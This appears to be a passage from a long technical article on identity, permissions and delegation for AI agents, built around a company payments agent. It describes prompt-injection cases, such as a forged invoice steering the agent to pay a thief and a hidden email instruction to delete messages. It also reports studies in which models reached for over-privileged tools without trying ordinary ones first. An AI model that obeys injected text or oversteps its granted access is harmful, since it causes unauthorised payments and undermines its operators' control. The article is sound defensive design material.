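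Ni and Liu (2026), in *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, propose adding more information about the agent to the evidence used to verify its identity. In their design, a proxy collects evidence from the operating system and hardware, and an identity server uses it to decide whether to issue or renew a credential. They point to a proposed format for claims about an agent's integrity, the origin of its training and its authorisation at run time. A common format would make agents easier to compare, but a claim about training is only as trustworthy as the party that signed it, because inspecting a running program won't reliably reveal its training data.

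An agent misled by prompt injection passes all these checks. After the payments agent reads a forged invoice, it is still running the approved code on the right machine, with the approved model and standing instructions, and it signs the payment with its own key. The forged text arrived through the mailbox tool, which the agent is supposed to use, so nothing that attestation measures has changed, and the agent will pass again at the next renewal. The company needs another control to stop such a payment, such as a block on payments to new accounts.

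SPIRE's helper relies on the operating system to report what is running, so an attacker who controls the operating system can give it false answers. Hardware-backed evidence addresses this weakness. A security chip can sign a record of the software the machine loaded at start-up, using a key the operating system can't read. A trusted execution environment runs a program in memory shielded from the rest of the machine. Kasselman and colleagues also suggest keeping the agent's private key in protected hardware where possible. This makes the key much harder to copy, although an intruder on the machine may still be able to make the agent sign requests.

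Getting such evidence to the finance system is harder. At WIMSE's July meeting, Tirumal Reddy and Nathanael Ritz proposed carrying it in the request, because evidence exchanged while setting up a secure connection stops at the proxy. One participant replied that the evidence has to be tied to the connection and cited a known vulnerability. Another thought combining proof about a platform with proof about a key was very complex. Proposals for this kind of attestation were still individual drafts in June, according to the IETF's list of the group's documents, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*.

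An agent needs a new attestation when its model changes, even if its code stays the same. It may choose different actions with the new model, so the company's tests with the old one are no longer a good guide. SPIRE's automatic renewal won't detect the change unless the registration entry covers the model. The model's developer therefore has to announce significant changes, including capability upgrades and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so that the company can test the agent again before approving the new version. If the approved version is part of the evidence, an agent with an unapproved model can't renew its certificate.

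Some descriptions of agents involve no attestation. Kasselman and colleagues allow an application to publish a file about itself at a web address and use that address as its OAuth identifier. An authorisation server that has never dealt with the application can fetch the file to get the application's name and other details. This shows that whoever published the file controls the address, but it is not evidence that the details are true. If an outside supplier-check agent describes itself as read-only, Dana's company should not rely on that claim until somebody it trusts has checked it.

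### Employer-issued and decentralised identity

With SPIRE, Dana's employer can run the server, write the registration entries and decide when to stop renewing a certificate. Ramil and colleagues favour decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which need no central issuer. An agent's operator creates a DID from a public key. Anyone can use the DID to find a document containing that key, often through a blockchain, and check the agent's signatures. Further facts about the agent come from verifiable credentials, which are statements that an issuer signs and the agent presents on request.

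The case for DIDs is strongest when agents work across organisations. Central issuance needs a registrar that everyone trusts, and Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits agents badly because operators can copy and retire them at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. Their approach also lets an agent disclose less about itself. In one of their examples, an auditor learns an agent's identifier and owner, but not its design or performance. The approach would be useful to Dana's company if it dealt with agents from forty suppliers, each on a different platform.

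Ramil and colleagues combine the DID with three other kinds of evidence. A fingerprint of the model includes a hash of its weights. A behavioural record covers measures such as response time and how often the agent refuses requests. A delegation record ties the agent to a responsible person for a limited period. They want to catch an operator who earns a good reputation with one model and then secretly swaps in another.

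This design seems unlikely to work reliably. It leaves out trusted hardware so that it can run on any machine, but an operator could then publish the hash of one model and run another. The behavioural record is meant to expose the swap. In the paper's example, the system flags an agent that takes 220 milliseconds to respond when it should take under 200. The paper acknowledges that competition for computing resources could cause the same delay. A careful attacker could also choose a replacement model with similar timing, and a single payment prompted by a forged invoice would barely affect a 30-day average. A company would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agents before letting this check block payments.

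Inside Dana's company, an employer-issued identity is the better choice. The finance system already trusts the employer, which knows which agents it has approved and can cut one off, so a DID would add little. Outside the company, somebody still has to vouch for an agent that has a DID, because anyone can create one. Ramil and colleagues themselves assume that attackers can register valid DIDs at negligible cost. A credit agency that receives a request from an unfamiliar DID has to find out whether a real company stands behind it, and for Dana's agent only the employer can confirm that.

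The employer could use both, giving the supplier-check agent a SPIFFE identity for internal use and a verifiable credential to show outsiders. Ramil and colleagues regard SPIFFE as complementary to their framework. Ni and Liu reach a similar result without DIDs. They propose a single credential that contains the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner, who may be a person or an organisation.

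The owner has to approve that credential, and Ni and Liu describe several ways to do this. If Dana approves requests on the laptop where the agent runs, a compromised agent might persuade Dana to sign something harmful. A central gateway can apply the company's rules to every request and suits a company with many agents, but an intruder who took over the gateway could forge approvals for all the agents.

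## Limiting what a credential allows and for how long

Once the finance system has verified that a request comes from Dana's payments agent, it still has to determine whether to carry it out. The company can limit the agent's permission by service, action, data, amount, time and number of uses. Each limit reduces the damage that a thief, a forged invoice or an ordinary mistake can do, but can also block a payment the company wanted to make.

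### From a broad scope to a precise rule

In OAuth, a scope is a label for what a token permits. A broad one for Dana's agent might be:

`payments.write`

With this scope, the agent could create a payment of any size to any account, and perhaps change or cancel payments that other clerks have prepared. The finance system's developers decide what the scope covers, and they could split it into `payments.prepare` and `payments.cancel`. But *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, not details such as the payee and the amount. The finance system therefore can't distinguish the payment Dana wanted from any other payment that the scope allows.

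Developers can also find it hard to pick the narrowest scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) draws on Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, in which several scopes may authorise the same method and Google leaves the choice to the developer. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that this applies to 24 of 37 methods in Google Calendar, and that some scopes with narrower-sounding names permit more methods. Sometimes there is no narrowest scope because neither option contains the other, as when one lets an agent read every supplier's record and the other lets it read and edit a single record.

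Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, replace the label with a structured description. A precise rule for Dana's agent could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "locations": ["finance.company.example"],
  "actions": ["prepare"],
  "invoices": "assigned_to_dana",
  "payee_accounts": "already_verified",
  "max_per_payment_eur": 5000,
  "max_per_day_eur": 25000,
  "uses_per_invoice": 1
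}
```

The extension supplies general fields such as `locations` and `actions`. The company would have to define the payment fields itself and program the finance system to enforce them.

Restricting a token to one service is called audience restriction. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes how OAuth does this with resource indicators. The agent names the service in its request, and the authorisation server issues a token for that service alone. If a malicious tool tricks the agent into handing over its mail token, the attacker can't use it to make payments.

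The credential lets the agent prepare payments, but not approve them or edit a supplier's bank details. An agent that could do both would be especially dangerous, because one forged invoice could lead it to change the supplier's account number and then approve a payment to the new account.

Listing the allowed actions works for payments because there are only a few. It works less well for a general office assistant, which may do things that nobody listed in advance. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) suggests instead limiting the resources such an agent can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets.

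Dana's agent has limits on data too. It may handle only Dana's invoices and pay only into accounts the company has already verified. The limit on accounts would have stopped the 12:40 payment, which went to an account the company had never used.

The rule caps both the size of each payment and the daily total. If it capped only single payments, at 5,000 euros, the agent could still pay a 50,000-euro invoice in ten parts.

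The rule doesn't include a time limit because the token has its own expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes after issue. The number of uses matters when a connection fails and the agent retries without knowing whether the first attempt worked. A token can't record its own uses, so the finance system has to count them and refuse a second payment for the same invoice.

### Checking each action

A token doesn't reflect changes that happen after the authorisation server issues it. A colleague might pay the invoice by hand, or a supplier's bank details might change an hour before the payment. So before creating a payment, the finance system sends the agent's identity, Dana's identity, the payee and the amount to a policy service, which looks up the current facts and permits or refuses the payment. NIST points to AuthZEN, a standard interface for such queries, which would let the company keep its rules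 in one place.

Common toolkits for building agents don't make this check automatically. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which is for payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. So a developer who gives Dana's agent a payment tool allows every payment the tool can make, unless the finance system sets its own limits.

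The policy should list what the agent may do, because lists of forbidden actions are easy to get around. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers. One of them tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Another reviewed paper reported that checking a strict policy before each tool call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero, provided nobody had compromised the checking software.

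Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the review relies on an honest policy author, and none addresses errors in the policy. If an administrator types 50,000 instead of 5,000, every check will work as designed and the agent will have ten times its intended limit. A second person should review changes to these rules, as many companies already require for changes to a supplier's bank details.

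### Telling the agent to use less power

Two experiments suggest that when an agent has broad access, telling it to use no more than it needs helps but isn't enough, though it would be easier than limiting the access itself.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, an agent has to record an employee's new manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

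Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks without first trying every ordinary one. Failures made this more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce this behavior, and one model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after such training.

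Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models. In this version, each ordinary tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The researchers labelled every tool with its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10, told the model to prefer the least privilege, or did both. Nothing enforced the advice. These are the results for five of the models:

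| Model | Tasks completed: no guidance | Tasks completed: labels and instruction | Completed without a powerful tool: no guidance | Completed without a powerful tool: labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.0% | 90.4% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.8% | 87.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 68.2% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.9% | 23.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
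| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 53.9% | 69.1% | 51.8% |

Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, but it still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks when given both kinds of guidance. With labels alone, most models that improved still turned to a powerful tool, but only after trying all the ordinary ones. As a control, the researchers also tested labels that gave each tool's response time, and these didn't reduce any model's use of powerful tools.

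The drop in completed tasks varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5 each completed about five percentage points fewer tasks with both kinds of guidance. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2% with labels alone, and it called tools that didn't exist in 296 of the 544 tasks, up from 96 without guidance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks under any condition. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. For a payments agent, that is a fairly good way to fail, since a late invoice costs less than a payment that skipped the company's checks.

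Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, so the exact rates are a poor guide to an agent that a company buys today. The experiments still support enforcement, because a company could have removed the powerful tools and every task would have been possible with the ordinary ones. In real work, however, an agent sometimes does need more access. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost depended on the model. A company should therefore test its own agent under the proposed limits before relying on them, and count the legitimate payments they block.

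### Granting permission only when the work needs it

According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent every tool its role might ever need, and the agent keeps them all for every task. The alternative is to start with few permissions and add more as the work requires.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that limits coding agents' permissions and can later withdraw them. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent may use at first, what it may request later, and which event ends each later permission. In one example, an agent can initially edit one program file. It requests access to a second file, which the contract allows, so PORTICO issues a temporary permission. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws that permission and rejects any attempt to use it again. PORTICO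 denies a request to read unrelated notes at every stage because the contract doesn't list them.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO then rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all ten. Temporary permissions also let agents finish legitimate work that a fixed, narrow set of permissions had blocked.

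Ten attempts are enough to show that the mechanism works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission. The results also depend on the contract that sets the agent's permissions. For Dana's agent, it might allow access to a supplier's contract while an invoice number doesn't match, and end that access when Dana resolves the mismatch. If nobody foresees that need, the agent will stall.

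The model shouldn't set its own permissions. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the narrowest scopes for a given plan, leading commercial models found the best answer only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Human developers also request too much access, and the same researchers found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised only for reading messages but requested permission to change and delete them.

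### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model never have access to an agent's credentials, because text in a model's input can reappear in its output. If the finance system's key is in the agent's instructions, a forged invoice could contain an instruction to include that key in an email. The program around the model can keep the credential out of the model's input by adding it to a request after the model has chosen the action.

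MiniScope goes further and keeps the real credentials away from the whole agent. It is an intermediary between the agent and the services it uses:

1. Dana gives the agent a task, and the agent draws up a plan of the calls it expects to make.
2. MiniScope works out the narrowest scopes that cover the plan.
3. If the agent lacks any of them, MiniScope asks Dana to allow them once, for this session or always, or to refuse.
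4. The agent receives a session token that works only with MiniScope.
5. The agent attaches this token to each call. MiniScope checks the call against the permissions Dana has granted.
6. If the call is allowed, MiniScope replaces the session token with Dana's real credential and forwards the call.

A thief who steals the session token can't use it directly on the mail server or the finance system. The agent also can't submit a harmless plan, obtain a real credential and then use it for something else.

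In the second step, MiniScope solves an optimisation problem. It scores each scope by the number of methods the scope permits, then looks for the set with the lowest total score that still covers every planned call. In tests with synthetic requests to ten real applications, MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. But the score is crude, because it treats a scope with one dangerous method as narrower than a scope with ten harmless ones. A company can use a different measure, and should do so for payments.

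Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to answer an email containing a hidden instruction to delete the message afterwards. Deleting requires a new permission, so MiniScope prompts the user, who can see that something is wrong. MiniScope doesn't protect against an attack that stays within permissions the user has already granted. If Dana has allowed the agent to prepare payments, a forged invoice can get it to change the payee without triggering a prompt.

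The company also ends up with one system that holds the credentials for everything its agents use, and that system needs stronger protection than any single agent does.

### What a thief can do with a stolen key

NIST notes that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, but that lost or misused long-lived credentials have caused many serious security incidents. Agents add to the risk because they carry keys between many tools and networks, any of which may leak them.

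Suppose the finance system accepts up to 20 evenly spaced payments an hour from Dana's agent, each of up to 5,000 euros, for a maximum of 100,000 euros an hour. A thief copies either a 90-day key on its tenth day or a 15-minute token five minutes after it is issued.

| What the attacker has | Time left | Most payments possible | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key with 80 days left | 1,920 hours | 38,400 | 192 million euros |
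| A token with 10 minutes left | 10 minutes | 4 | 20,000 euros |
| Influence over the agent itself | Until somebody stops it | 20 an hour | 100,000 euros an hour |

Any company would notice the theft within 80 days, and its bank account would probably be empty before then. But even if somebody cancelled the key after one day, the thief could have taken 2.4 million euros. The token would have stopped working whether or not anyone noticed the theft.

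If the finance system limits the number of payments per hour but doesn't space them out, a thief could make all 20 in the token's last ten minutes and take 100,000 euros. The comparison also assumes that the thief has only the access token. Many OAuth systems also give an application a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. A thief who can use it can keep making payments after the first access token expires. Proof of possession would make either token useless without the agent's secret key.

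Short expiry does little against an attacker who steers the agent. If a forged invoice has persuaded Dana's agent to pay a thief, the agent will still obtain a fresh token every 15 minutes, as designed, so the thief never needs to hold a credential. The limits on data and amount help much more. The precise rule would block payments to unverified accounts, and even if the thief had got an account verified, the loss would be limited to 25,000 euros a day.

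### Revoking a permission early

Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. How fast it takes effect depends on how the finance system checks tokens. Some tokens contain all the information the system needs, along with the authorisation server's signature. The finance system can check such a token by itself, so it may keep accepting the token after the server has revoked it. Other tokens are meaningless strings, and the finance system has to query the authorisation server to find out what each one permits, which is called introspection. This adds a request each time, but the finance system detects a revocation the next time the agent uses the token, unless the system reuses an earlier response.

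A company's systems can also alert one another to security events. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework for this, which covers events such as a disabled account, a revoked session, a suspected token replay or a change in risk. A system that receives an alert should end sessions, discard stored tokens, reduce the agent's access or check its permissions again. If Dana's account closes at noon, the identity provider can notify the finance system immediately instead of waiting for the agent's last token to expire.

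A company can revoke some of the agent's permissions without shutting it down. If the agent suddenly proposes payments to three unfamiliar accounts, the company could remove its permission to prepare payments but let it keep reading invoices while somebody investigates.

Kasselman and colleagues make subscribing to these alerts optional, but they require any system that receives one to act on it "without undue delay". For a payments agent, the company should define that delay in seconds and test whether the finance system meets the limit. Otherwise, the company may learn only during an attack that the finance system never subscribed.

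Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a delayed action can still run after its approval has ended. If the agent schedules a payment on Monday to go out on Friday, and the company revokes its access on Wednesday, the finance system will still send the money unless it checks the permission again on Friday. Revocation also has to reach the supplier-check agent if that agent is still working under Dana's authority.

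### Asking a person to approve

A human approver may know things that no policy service can look up. Dana may remember that a supplier never mentioned changing banks, and can call the supplier to check. Approval also leaves a record that someone considered this particular payment, which the agent's general permission doesn't provide.

The authorisation server must receive the approval in a form it can verify. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click on "OK" in the agent's own window is not sufficient authorisation, because a faulty or compromised agent could report a click that never happened. The server can instead send an approval request to Dana's phone, though Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to cases where the agent needs an answer in the middle of a task.

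Approval stops being a useful check when there are too many requests. At 20 payments an hour, Dana would have to approve one every three minutes. NIST compares this to an attack in which a thief who has the victim's password keeps sending login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one to make them stop. Frequent prompts also get people used to answering an agent's questions, and NIST warns that an agent could ask for a password this way.

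Companies often either give an agent unrestricted access to files or require constant approval of its actions. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between these two extremes.

Grouping related actions reduces the number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. The security-conscious user saw about a quarter as many prompts as when each method needed separate approval. Fixed rules and a language model simulated the users, so the study can't show whether real people would read the prompts.

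Dana could also approve a whole plan, which NIST calls a "flight plan". On Monday morning the agent might propose paying 14 invoices for a total of 31,200 euros over two days, all to accounts the company has used before. Dana can compare the list with the invoices and notice an odd total, which is hard when payments appear one at a time.

But the agent can't always know its plan in advance. Zhou and Zhang point out that it may discover what it needs only after seeing intermediate results, and that a changed contact can invalidate an earlier approval. Dana's approval should therefore cover specific invoices, amounts and bank accounts, and the agent should have to ask again if any of them changes. Zhou and Zhang describe one system, SUDP, that enforces this. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the description the user approved.

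For Dana's company, the sensible arrangement is to approve routine payments as a plan and ask separately about new bank details. That question should show the old and new account numbers and go to someone who has time to call the supplier.

### Limiting reach but not use

A reader who commented on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but "not what the agent does with the permission". Dana's agent, for instance, might pay an invoice three weeks early because the money was available, without breaking any rule. Rashidi cites some evidence for this concern from a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's review addressed the problem.

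The objection is strongest against broad permissions. An agent with `payments.write` can misuse its access by paying a stranger, whereas the precise rule blocks that payment. By describing permissions in more detail, a company can turn many questions about how an agent uses its access into questions about what it can access. For example, adding a due date to the rule could stop early payments.

*Beyond OAuth* tries to do this automatically. Its system, PAuth, uses the user's request to work out which operations and values the task needs, and the service accepts only those. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. Dana's instruction to pay the invoices due this week contains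 no amounts or account numbers. Those are in the invoices, which an attacker can forge, so the company would have to take them from a record the attacker can't edit instead.

No rule about the agent would stop every bad payment. The agent might pay 4,800 euros to a verified supplier, on time and only once, for goods that never arrived. A human clerk with the right permissions could do the same. Accounts departments catch this by comparing each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record before paying, and the company should apply that check to the agent's payments too.

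## Passing authority from a person to an agent and onward

The payments agent's token covers one agent at one service. When that agent calls the supplier-check agent, it has to pass on Dana's authority. The supplier database then receives a request from a program Dana has never dealt with, and it must be able to trace that request back to Dana. A company can have a central server issue a new token at every step, or let each agent add its own signed link to a chain.

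### A token for the payments agent

The established method is token exchange, an extension to OAuth that the IETF published as RFC 8693. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines how a program trades one token for another at the authorisation server. For Dana's agent, the exchange works like this:

1. The payments agent sends the server two tokens. The "subject token" represents Dana, and the "actor token" represents the agent.
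2. The agent names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the company's rules.
4. The server issues a new token that identifies both Dana and the agent.

The contents of the new token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://finance.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/payments-agent"
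  },
  "scope": "payments.prepare",
  "nbf": 1796301000,
  "exp": 1796301900
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, here the company's authorisation server |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the service that may accept the token |
| `sub` | The subject, the user for whom the agent acts |
| `act` | The actor, the party using the token |
| `scope` | What the token permits |
| `nbf` and `exp` | When the token starts and stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 15 minutes apart) |

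The finance system uses `sub` to check that Dana may still prepare payments, and `act` to apply the agent's own limit. Without the `act` field, the token would look exactly like Dana's own.

The agent has to send both tokens to get this result. If it sends only Dana's, the exchange produces impersonation. Even when the agent sends both, the standard lets the server omit the actor. A company can therefore adopt token exchange and still have logs that show only Dana, so an auditor should ask to see the contents of a real token.

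Dana's original token can also carry a field called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for Dana. If it names the payments agent, the server can refuse any other program that presents Dana's token. The field is optional, and it only helps if the server authenticates the program making the request. Jones warns that without that check, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

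Token exchange gives another reason to restrict each token to one service. If the payments agent asks for one token for the finance system and the supplier database, with permission to prepare payments and read supplier records, the standard treats this as a request for both permissions at both services.

### Adding the supplier-check agent

Suppose the payments agent now asks the supplier-check agent to verify some bank details. It sends a token meant for that agent, which the supplier-check agent trades for one that works at the supplier database. The IETF standard represents the two steps by nesting one `act` field inside another:

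```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.company.example",
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/supplier-check-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/payments-agent"
    }
  },
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
  "exp": 1796301600
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making the request now, and the inner one identifies the agent that had the authority before it. In a longer chain, the earliest agent would be the most deeply nested. Dana stays in `sub` throughout.

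The database must ignore the payments agent when it decides whether to allow the request. Under the standard, earlier actors are "informational only", and a service may consider only the current actor and the main fields of the token. If the company wants the supplier-check agent to see bank details only when the payments agent asked for them, the database can't enforce that rule by reading the inner `act`. The authorisation server would have to enforce it during the exchange, by leaving bank details out of the scope unless the payments agent asked for them.

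The nested fields also contain only identities. They don't record what each agent was allowed to do or for how long, so the database can't use them to check whether the supplier-check agent received less authority than the payments agent had. The server should issue a narrower token at each exchange, but the standard permits this without requiring it.

### What a dishonest agent in the middle can misstate

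The authorisation server signs the token, so the supplier-check agent can't delete the payments agent from it or write in somebody else. But the agent chooses which tokens to send to the server, so it can still mislead to some extent.

The supplier-check agent might also work for another clerk, Sam, and hold valid tokens from both clerks' tasks. While working on Sam's request, it could present the token from Dana's task. The server has to validate each token, but the standard doesn't require it to check that the tokens belong to the same task. The server could then issue a properly signed token recording that Dana's request led to this lookup, when Sam's did. Requiring `may_act` wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier-check agent is allowed to act for Dana.

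A dishonest agent can also hide a participant. If the supplier-check agent gives its bearer token to an unregistered helper, the database can identify only the supplier-check agent. Proof of possession makes this harder, although the agent could still sign requests for the helper.

A nested `act` field gives a reasonable history of delegation if the company trusts its authorisation server and every agent that exchanges tokens. It is much weaker evidence if an outside firm runs one of those agents. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) aim to fix this in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. They observe that the standard permits nested actors without common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. Their draft defines six versions of such rules. In the "declared" versions, a token can disclose the full chain, a subset of it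 or only the actor, and there are also "verified" versions. Offering a choice makes sense because the supplier database may need the whole chain, while a credit agency doesn't need to know how the company organises its agents. The draft is still only a proposal, and the June version expires on 17 December 2026.

### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, the authorisation server vouches for the whole arrangement. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the user a larger part. They want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that this person granted the necessary permission. Their design uses these tokens:

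| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The identity provider | Who Dana is, as in an ordinary login |
| Agent ID token | The identity provider, after Dana registers the agent | The agent's identifier, and possibly its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | Dana, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the limits of the delegation, and when it expires or how to revoke it |

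The delegation token can refer to the other tokens by their hashes, so nobody can attach Dana's delegation to a different agent. It can also include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services should report what the agent did.

Dana's signature is better evidence of consent than a server's record that Dana clicked "agree", as long as Dana controls the signing key. If the key is stored on the laptop where the agent runs, the agent might be able to sign its own delegation.

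The agent ID token can help a service detect an agent's limitations. South and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a text-only agent to read patient records. One record includes a video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent recommends a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the medical portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested human review of the video. Dana's company might have the same problem with an agent that can't read scanned invoices.

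South and colleagues acknowledge that the design has drawbacks. Users may have to sign in separately for every service an agent needs, and the identity provider can see which services each agent visits. The second drawback matters less when the provider is Dana's employer, which already has most of that information.

### Turning plain language into rules

Dana is unlikely to write a permission rule in code. South and colleagues propose that the user describe the limits in ordinary language. A language model would then translate them into a structured rule, which the user would review before it takes effect. In their example, a user lets an agent read and edit folders about a project but not financial ones. The model finds the relevant folders, lists the ones the agent may use and explicitly denies access to one called "financials2023".

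Suppose Dana writes: "Pay my invoices up to 5,000 euros, but only to suppliers we've paid before." The model could produce either of these rules:

```
"payee": "existing_supplier"
"payee_account": "previously_paid"
```

Both are fair readings of the sentence. The first would have allowed the 12:40 payment if the invoice named an existing supplier, while the second would have blocked it because the bank account was new. A clerk who glances at the first rule would probably approve it.

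South and colleagues recognise that reviewers may miss such errors, particularly in long rules, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write an overly broad rule. They left testing the translation to future work, so the paper gives no error rate. A company that tries this should show Dana how the rule would apply to some recent payments, including one with changed bank details, because Dana can judge those examples far more easily than a line of code.

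They rely mostly on limits that ordinary software can enforce. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as databases or folders, and recommend enforcing the limits on resources. Instructions about tasks can then guide the agent within those limits. Even if an attacker misleads the model, it can't open a database that the limits exclude.

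The method also applies when one agent makes a request to another. A project management agent might ask an accounting agent for financial data and pass on its own limits in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a structured interpretation of those limits, perhaps read-only access to two columns of a particular dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This catches honest misunderstandings, but it does little against a dishonest accounting agent unless the system that holds the data also enforces the approved rule.

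### Chains that each agent can narrow

Token exchange requires a request to the authorisation server at every hop. Some other kinds of token let an agent narrow its authority by itself before passing it on, which is called attenuation. The supplier-check agent can therefore never receive more authority than the payments agent has.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a function called HMAC. It combines a secret and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the secret. A service with secret key *k* starts a macaroon by computing

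*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

and gives *s*₀ to the payments agent. To add the limit "read only", the agent computes

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read only")

and passes on *s*₁ with the text of the limit, keeping *s*₀ to itself. The supplier-check agent can add further limits in the same way. It can't remove "read only", because that would require *s*₀, which it can't work out from *s*₁. The service knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches.

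Every service that checks a macaroon therefore needs the secret that created it, and could use that secret to create new ones. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) considers this a serious weakness when many parties have to verify a chain. Biscuit tokens avoid it by using public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without being able to forge one. A Biscuit consists of signed blocks, with limits written in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each holder can add a block but can't change the earlier ones.

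Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit tokens for chains of agents. It adds a way to look up an agent's public key and rules for carrying the token in common agent protocols. For the supplier check, the chain might contain two blocks:

| | Block 0 | Block 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | The company's system, for Dana | The payments agent |
| Given to | The payments agent | The supplier-check agent |
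| Permissions | Prepare payments, read supplier records | Read supplier records |
| Budget | 5,000 euros | 0 euros |
| Expires | 12:45 | 12:42 |
| Further delegations allowed | One | None left |
| Reason | Not required | "Check bank details on an invoice" |

(AIP actually counts budgets in US cents.) When the supplier-check agent presents this chain, the supplier database makes these checks:

1. It finds the company's public key and verifies the signatures on every block.
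2. It confirms that each block's permissions, budget and expiry time stay within those of the block before.
3. It counts the delegations and compares them with the maximum in Block 0.
4. It confirms that the chain hasn't expired and that Block 1 gives a reason.
5. It checks whether every block allows the requested action.

If *P*₀ is the set of permissions in Block 0 and *P*₁ the set in Block 1, a valid chain must satisfy *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁, and so on for any further blocks. The supplier-check agent could write a Block 2 that gives itself permission to prepare payments, but the database would reject the chain.

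This protection applies only within a single chain. The payments agent could give ten helpers a budget of 5,000 euros each, and all ten chains would be valid even though together they allow 50,000 euros. AIP limits the budget of each token but doesn't keep a running total, so the finance system still has to add up what Dana's agents spend.

### How the Agent Identity Protocol performed

Prakash tested Python and Rust versions of AIP. Verifying a token for a single hop took an average of 0.189 milliseconds in Python and 0.049 in Rust. Each further delegation added about 340 to 380 bytes. After five delegations, a chain was under 2.5 kilobytes, and verifying it took less than a millisecond in either language.

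The delay AIP added was negligible compared with the time a language model takes. In ten runs where one agent passed a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%.

Prakash also made 100 attempts at each of six attacks, and compared AIP with an ordinary signed token that had no rules about delegation:

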